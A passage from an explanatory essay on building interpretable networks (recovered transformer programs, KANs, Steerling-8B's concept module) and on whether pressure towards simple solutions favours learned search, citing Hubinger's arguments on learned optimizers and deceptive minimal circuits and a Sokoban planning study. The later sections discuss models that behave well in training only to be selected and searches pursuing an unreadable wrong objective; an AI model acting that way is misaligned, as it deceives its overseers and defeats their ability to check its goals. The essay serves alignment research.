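Next they prune the program with trainable switches, as in circuit pruning, and replace the remaining operations with simple standard ones where possible. Both programs shrank to the same three lines. An attention head averages over all the tokens so far to get each character's share, and the character with the largest share is the answer.

The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched the network's output on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

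| Type of task | Networks worked on longer inputs | Of these, program recovered | Networks failed on longer inputs | Of these, program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule-based artificial languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The recovered sorting program is much simpler than the one that Friedman and colleagues' constrained network learned. At each step, attention favours the smallest number larger than the current one, the next operation picks it out, and the network stops when no larger number remains.

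Another program tracks brackets nested up to four deep. Its attention averages over the text, like the bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer that failed on long lists. Huang and colleagues' network subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones and compares the result with four times the share of the start marker. There is always one start marker, so its share shrinks at the same rate as the others as the text gets longer, and the comparison stays correct at any length. The dense network therefore learned a sounder rule than the sparse one, although on a much narrower task.

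Training had found a function that a short program could compute, but the network stored it in far more weights than the program needs. The extra complexity came from how the network stored the function, so researchers could remove it afterwards without constraining training. This weakens the case for constraints on such tasks, and it is also evidence against the idea that ordinary networks have little complexity that can be removed.

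A program that agrees with the network on 90 per cent of inputs may be missing part of what the network computes. Line counts leave out the tables inside each line. For one copying task, a recovered program stores statistics about every possible run of three symbols, which would take 17,576 entries for an alphabet of 26. For each task, the researchers tried many network sizes and settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs, so the success rate is weak evidence about a typical training run.

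The failures may be more relevant to large models. The researchers could not extract programs from any of the six networks that failed on longer inputs, and they suspect that these networks rely on tangled heuristics. When they required a match only at the training lengths, they could extract programs from only some of the six. They also doubt that a whole language model could be a simple program, because its training text covers so much grammar and world knowledge. It might still contain short programs for particular jobs. For example, real language models have induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by the same two-step method as the letter-and-number network above.

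### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has a learned curve on each connection instead of a weight, and its neurons just add up the outputs of these curves. Multiplication shows how people can read formulas from such a network, because

*xy* = ½(*x* + *y*)² − ½(*x*² + *y*²).

The first layer needs two neurons. One uses straight lines to compute *x* + *y*, and the other uses parabolas to compute *x*² + *y*². The output neuron then halves the square of the first sum and subtracts half of the second. Someone who plots the six curves can recognise each shape and write down the formula.

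Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. These one-variable functions can be so jagged that nobody could learn or interpret them, so the theorem does not guarantee a readable network for every task. The number of functions stays small because each can be arbitrarily complicated, which moves the complexity into the individual functions.

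Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced KANs in their current form in 2024 and reported that these networks fit formulas from mathematics and physics more accurately than ordinary networks, with fewer parameters. But each curve needs several numbers to describe it, so a KAN has many times as many parameters as an ordinary network with the same number of neurons. *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) therefore compared the two kinds of network at equal numbers of parameters or operations. KANs did better at fitting formulas, while ordinary networks generally did better on standard machine-learning datasets and on vision, language and audio tasks.

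Yu and colleagues then replaced the activation functions in ordinary networks with the type of learned curve that KANs use. These networks also matched or beat KANs on formulas, but did not improve much on other tasks. The smooth curves, which suit smooth formulas, seem to account for most of KANs' advantage there, so the readable layout did not improve the fit.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs, whose report is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, a method called diffusion, and has a concept module just before its output layer. The module splits the vector that the transformer produces for each token, *h*, into three parts:

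*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, *u*, is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each part makes an exact, separate contribution to the score of every possible next token. A user can therefore list the concepts that contributed most.

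This exactness is easy to achieve because the residual is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*. As long as the model keeps the whole residual and nobody edits the concepts, the three parts add up to *h*, and the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. Only training pushes the model to use the concepts. The developers randomly drop the residual, train the model to predict concept labels, and often replace its predicted concepts with the labelled ones. They considered leaving out the residual, but kept it because the loss of capability was too large.

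They report that 88 per cent of the contributions to the output scores pass through the concept module, counting named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 2 units, unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the module's share would be 89 per cent, but the named concepts' share would be only 22 per cent.

A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Its activation is a number between 0 and 1, and training the model to predict tokens can push that number to encode other information, much as data can be hidden in the digits of a weight. To limit leakage, the developers fed the model labelled concepts instead of its own predictions at least half of the time during pretraining.

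The transformer before the module is dense and makes up about 96 per cent of the parameters. A user can learn that a concept such as "academic and commercial publishing" raised the score of a word, but not how the transformer detected the concept. Any plan, inference or memorised fact used in that step is as hard to inspect as in an ordinary model.

Labelling required a large amount of work outside the model. A separate AI system had to label about 11 billion passages, more than a trillion tokens in all. In a small test, people rated how well concept names fitted lists of associated words. AI-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names scored 3.50, so the labels at least look sensible.

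To measure the module's effect on performance, the developers trained smaller diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, at several sizes for each of four compute budgets. They conclude that the module causes a small offset that stays fixed as models scale.

The loss of ordinary next-token models fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.060. With the module, the exponent was −0.070, so models with it started further behind but caught up as compute increased. The developers attribute this to the fixed list of concepts, which takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent at 8 billion. They do not expect the steeper trend to continue. For Steerling-8B, a straight extrapolation of the trend for diffusion models with the module predicted a loss of about 2.25, and a better-fitting curve predicted 2.61. The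 actual loss was 2.72.

The comparison therefore gives decent evidence that the module's overhead shrinks in larger models, but weaker evidence about Steerling-8B itself, because the matched pairs were all smaller models. The developers also compared Steerling-8B's benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and it came within about 10 per cent of their average. Those models also differ in data and training method, so this comparison does not isolate the module's effect on performance, and the results come from the developers themselves.

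Some of the early problems had little to do with interpretability. After pretraining, the model scored 14 per cent on a set of school maths problems and 5 per cent on a set of programming tasks. The developers blame this on too little maths and code in the training data. Its general knowledge scores had fallen during the second half of training, which they attribute to masking too many tokens. They addressed both problems in a further training phase.

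Another problem did involve the concepts, as a named direction for one did not by itself give reliable control over it. When the developers pushed the pretrained model towards a chosen concept, the concept appeared in the text more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt, but the writing got much worse. On a combined score out of 2, pushing reached 1.02 and prompting 1.16. About a third of concepts never became active, however hard the developers pushed. Training had not included such pushes up to that point, so the developers added them in the later phase.

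### Short rules and many small regularities

| Model | Constraint | Where it did well | Where it fell short | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | Named variables, simple matching rules | Counting; finding names; most text classification | Longer sequences, larger vocabularies; question topics | Hard to train; long programs and a word table |
| Discrete Transformer | Separate numbers, two-input arithmetic | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks; five continuous tasks | Two tasks failed outright | May need more layers for longer inputs |
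| KANs | A learned curve on each connection | Fitting formulas | Vision, language, audio and standard datasets | Several parameters per connection |
| Steerling-8B | Concept module before the output layer | Benchmarks within about 10% of models with 2–16 times the compute | Early tests of maths, code and control over concepts | Labels for over a trillion tokens; an unexplained residual |

One explanation for this pattern is that a constraint reduces performance only slightly when a short rule solves the task, and more when the task requires a very large number of small regularities. A short rule fits easily into a restricted network. Language has countless regularities, such as which preposition follows which verb or who wrote which book, and each has to be stored somewhere.

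A constraint that limits how many regularities a network can learn could reduce its performance on a complex task but not on a simple one. Suppose a task has a million regularities, and that the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A network that has learned the 100,000 most common covers 84 per cent of cases. If the constraint limits the network to 10,000, coverage drops to 68 per cent. If the task has only ten regularities, the network can learn them all with or without the constraint, so coverage doesn't drop.

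The KAN results and the recovered programs fit this explanation. Weight-sparse transformers also fit it, because they needed at least a hundred times as much compute as a dense model to predict Python code equally well.

But a short rule is not enough, because training may not find it. Reversing a string has a short rule that satisfies every restriction on a Transformer Program, yet training did not find it at length 16. Training also missed the short rule for parity, even when the objective rewarded short descriptions. The rule also has to be short in the form that the constraint allows. Parity takes an enormous list of AND rules, but a network that can multiply two numbers at each step can compute it with a short chain of multiplications.

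A constraint doesn't always reduce accuracy on a task with many small regularities. Judging whether a film review is positive depends on thousands of words, each slightly positive or negative, and the Transformer Program did as well as the ordinary network. These regularities mostly add up, so a table of words and a weighted sum can hold them, and people can check the entries one at a time. Constraints probably reduce accuracy when a great many regularities also interact, as they do when a word's meaning depends on the rest of the page. Identifying the topic of a question depends more on word order, and the constrained network lost a few points on that task, though this is only one small dataset and the training method could have caused the loss.

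Steerling-8B seems to be the strongest counterexample, since its module reduces performance only slightly on general text. But the module restricts only the last step and lets through whatever the concepts miss, so the transformer before it can store and combine regularities as freely as any other. Transformer Programs restrict every step, and they lost much more performance on the harder algorithmic tasks. The two results are compatible if the loss also depends on how much of the network's computation a constraint covers.

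## Whether the simplest solution would contain a learned search

Even if a constraint leads training to a simpler network that performs equally well, the risks from learned optimization may be no lower. A very short search procedure can produce a great many behaviours, so pressure towards compact solutions might favour networks that search.

### The compression argument

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues consider tasks where performing well requires a complicated policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Training also tends to favor simple networks. A network can be simple and still perform well by storing a procedure that works out each action when the situation arises, instead of storing the actions.

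Their example is a network that has to output a path through one long maze. It could store every turn or a general method for finding a path through any maze. If each junction on the path offers two ways to go, storing the turns takes one bit per junction, so a path-finding program of 2,000 bits is the shorter description once the path has more than 2,000 junctions. The program would also solve every other maze, although the network was trained on only one.

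They add a second argument, about variety. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend and *N* different situations to prepare for, each needing its own policy. If the network does *x* bits of searching itself in each situation, and learning to search that well costs training *f*(*x*) bits, each situation receives

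(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 bits, and learning a search that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 4,000 of them. With 100 situations, training alone gives each one 100 bits, while learning to search gives 60 + 20 = 80. With 1,000 situations, training alone gives 10 bits and learning to search gives 6 + 20 = 26. The two strategies tie at 200 situations, and above that learning to search gives more bits. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

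A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. A search repeats its work every time the network runs, so the penalty favours networks that do the work in advance, during training, and store the results. They therefore hypothesised that penalties on description length favour learned search and penalties on running time disfavour it.

Even if the shortest solution is a search, training may not find it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on whether AI systems might scheme, notes that Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down. He finds that such discussions are often vague about the sense in which gradient descent selects for simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that training moves in small steps that each improve performance, and that a search may be useless until a large part of it is in place. Shaw and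 colleagues' transformers missed a very short solution to parity even when the objective rewarded short descriptions, and a search procedure could be just as hard to reach.

### Tic-tac-toe as a table and as a search

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to compare the two kinds of solution exactly. A program can play it perfectly with minimax, which tries every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming that the program always picks its best move and the opponent always picks the move that is worst for the program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the method as a few lines of code that visit every node of the game tree.

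The number of nodes is easy to check by hand. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ways to play the first five moves. The first player has already won in 1,440 of them. The other 13,680 games each have four possible sixth moves, which makes 54,720 games of six moves. Different orders of play often lead to the same board, so there are far fewer boards than games.

| Marks on the board | Distinct boards | Nodes the search visits |
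|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 252 | 504 |
| 4 | 756 | 3,024 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 15,120 |
| 6 | 1,520 | 54,720 |
| 7 | 1,140 | 148,176 |
| 8 | 390 | 200,448 |
| 9 | 78 | 127,872 |
| Total | 5,478 | 549,946 |

Both totals agree with those that Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, got by running such a search. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* lists the 958 boards on which a game can end, and these need no move, so a complete table has 4,520 entries. With 15 bits to identify the board and 4 bits for the move, the table takes about 86,000 bits. A search program of 400 characters takes 3,200. The description is about 27 times shorter, but choosing the first move means visiting 549,946 nodes instead of looking up one entry. (Once each player has moved, the average search is down to about 7,600 nodes.)

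The table can shrink too. Lomont treated rotated and reflected boards as the same, which leaves 765, and then kept only boards that the player's own moves can lead to. That leaves 96 entries, and a player using them never loses. At 19 bits an entry, the table takes about 1,800 bits, plus some code to match up rotated boards, so it is probably about as short as the search. The search can also be made faster with little extra code. Three added lines that skip boards already seen cut Lomont's node count from 549,946 to 16,168, but they use some memory.

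Tic-tac-toe shows how a search can compress a table, but it is a poor candidate for a game in which training would have to learn a search. Hubinger and colleagues cite it as a task that simple rules solve. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly, without training. The tic-tac-toe network plays perfectly in a single pass, using a few tactical rules and a list of fewer than 100 exceptions.

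In bigger games, the table quickly becomes larger than the code for a search, which hardly grows. A checkers database that covers 39 trillion positions takes up 237 gigabytes even after compression. Garrido Merchán's networks also did poorly when a game required planning several moves ahead. In two chess endgames, they found an immediate checkmate in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent when they played the whole endgame against an opponent. A player with the same hand-written evaluation that also looked two moves ahead (one by each side) beat the networks in every game.

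A network with one entry per position played both endgames exactly, so the architecture could represent perfect play. The language model could not derive a compact version without search. That fits the compression argument, but failing to find a compact circuit by reasoning is weak evidence that none exists, and gradient descent might find circuits that a language model would miss.

### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

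If short descriptions favour search, perhaps a preference for small computations would prevent it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain an unwanted optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so every step of a computation needs its own gates. (These are not the circuits that researchers extract from a trained network.) A tic-tac-toe search that visits about 550,000 nodes needs gates for every visit, even if the program for it is short.

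Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain an optimizer with a goal of its own. Such an optimizer would solve the problem only because doing so served its goal, so at some point it would have to work out whether to do the job well. A circuit that skipped this step and simply did the job would be smaller. Proving this is hard, partly because the unwanted reasoning could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could find and remove it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" made the stronger conjecture that minimal circuits cannot be optimizers at all, but labelled it speculative.

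Later in 2019, Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that minimal circuits might be dangerous after all. By a deceptive model he meant one that behaves well in training because that gets it selected, or more broadly one that fails harmfully in new situations. His argument runs:

1. For some set of natural tasks, the fastest solution is to do machine learning: search for a good policy, then run it. "Classify this image according to this training data" could be such a task.
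2. On at least one task in the set, this learning process finds a deceptive policy, for instance because it looks for simple programs and the simplest one is deceptive.
3. Someone can combine all the tasks into one big task.
4. The smallest circuit for the big task is the same learning procedure, so on one kind of input it finds and runs the deceptive policy.

A preference for small circuits constrains the circuit that does the learning but not the policies it finds, so a minimal circuit can find policies that are not minimal. Hubinger thought the problem might go away if the circuit searched only over minimal circuits, but left open how to arrange that.

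One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit also has that property. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends entirely on the first two premises.

Another commenter disputed the first. They argued that people use machine learning because they cannot write a program that recognises images directly. If they could, the direct program would be faster, and the smallest circuit is by definition the one they would write if they knew how. Such a circuit could check which task it faces and run a stored policy for it. Hubinger had anticipated part of this, arguing that stored policies take more gates with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If the learner takes a million gates and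 each stored policy takes 1,000, the learner is smaller for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. He also expected something like gradient descent to be hard to beat at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (one shaped like a bowl).

The commenter accepted that a giant table would lose on enough tasks, but still expected good heuristics to beat general-purpose learning. This seems to be the main disagreement, and neither side had a proof. The history of machine learning doesn't settle it, because which methods people can find is weak evidence of which circuits are smallest. Hubinger wrote that a preference for speed might still be part of a solution, but couldn't be all of it.

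### A readable search with an unreadable objective

Finding a search in a network is only part of understanding the network, because a search needs a way to propose actions, a model that predicts their results, and an objective that scores those results. In tic-tac-toe these parts are all small. The rules fit in a few lines and the objective is three in a row, so understanding the search procedure is enough to understand the player.

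In chess, a full search would never finish. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million positions, and each further move multiplies that by 35. Programs therefore stop after some number of moves and use an evaluation function to estimate how good the resulting position is. Modern programs learn this function from games. If the function is a neural network with 10 million weights at 8 bits each, and the search takes 3,200 bits, the search is 0.004 per cent of the program's description. A person could read the entire search and still not know which positions the program rates highly, or why.

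The same could happen in a network that a constraint had made simpler. The search loop might be short and easy to trace, while most of the remaining bits sit in an objective or a world model that nobody can read. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the agent that seeks red things and the agent that seeks doors could share an identical search and differ only in a small part of the objective. Finding the loop would still show researchers where to look for the objective, and they could then test how it ranks outcomes in situations of their choice.

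A network that does not search can still be unsafe. If training fills a table with the moves of a search that has the wrong objective, the table makes the same wrong moves but contains no objective to inspect. In situations the table does not cover, it has no useful answer, whereas a search can competently pursue the wrong objective, which is the case that most worried Hubinger and colleagues.

### Learned search in networks that play Sokoban

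The best evidence that small networks can learn something like a search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent can push but not pull, so one wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game's rules. The network applies the same three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

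*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) found that the agent represents its future moves and their consequences at the memory positions that correspond to the squares involved. Bush and colleagues believe the agent plans by applying a learned search to a learned, implicit model of the game.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism from the weights. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board, and 59 of them hold planned paths. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. One set of weights starts paths at the boxes and the targets. Another set extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative values, which the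 same extension weights carry back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. When paths conflict, the more strongly active one suppresses the other.

To test this, the researchers erased the information the path channels carried from one step to the next, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level. That would be hard to explain if they had misread what those weights do.

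The account is partial. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels and analysed only one network in detail, though simpler checks on four others trained from different random starts gave similar results. It is also debatable whether the network is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It builds candidate plans and drops bad ones, but it chooses between paths by how strongly each is activated, which is hard to recognise as an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like".

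These experiments don't test the compression argument, because nobody trained the same network with and without a pressure towards short descriptions to see whether the pressure made search appear more often. Sokoban rewards planning, and the architecture suits planning because the network can loop, remember, and use the same weights at every square. The Sokoban network is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' prediction that memory would make learned search more likely. People can also partly read the network's learned search, even though nobody trained it to be readable. It probably helps that each channel lines up with the board.

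### What different constraints would favour

A constraint that rewards short descriptions should favour search most when the task is varied and the network can reuse its weights. Without a loop, each further step of the search needs its own layers, so the search no longer has a short description. Musat's theorem, which links small weights to short programs, also assumes a network that can loop. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has little room for a long search in a single pass. But a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning can loop, because it reads its own output on the next pass.

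Limiting the number of operations should favour stored results and quick heuristics over a long search at run time, but it would also make the network larger, leaving more to read. If Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits is right, the limit could also fail to prevent search on tasks so varied that learning at run time takes the fewest operations.

The effect of allowing fewer connections per neuron is harder to predict. Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections among the biases towards simplicity, which they argue favour search. But an ordinary transformer uses each weight about once per token, so removing weights reduces the number of operations in a pass as well as the length of the description. This makes a weight-sparse transformer more like a Boolean circuit, where every step adds to the size, than a short program that can run for any length of time. In a recurrent network,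 the same constraint would shorten the description without limiting how often the network reuses the remaining weights, so it would tend to favour search.

A concept bottleneck near the output, like the one in Steerling-8B, does little to encourage or discourage a learned search in the dense layers before it. If those layers would have learned a search without the bottleneck, they could probably still learn it with one, and the named concepts would show at most the search's result.
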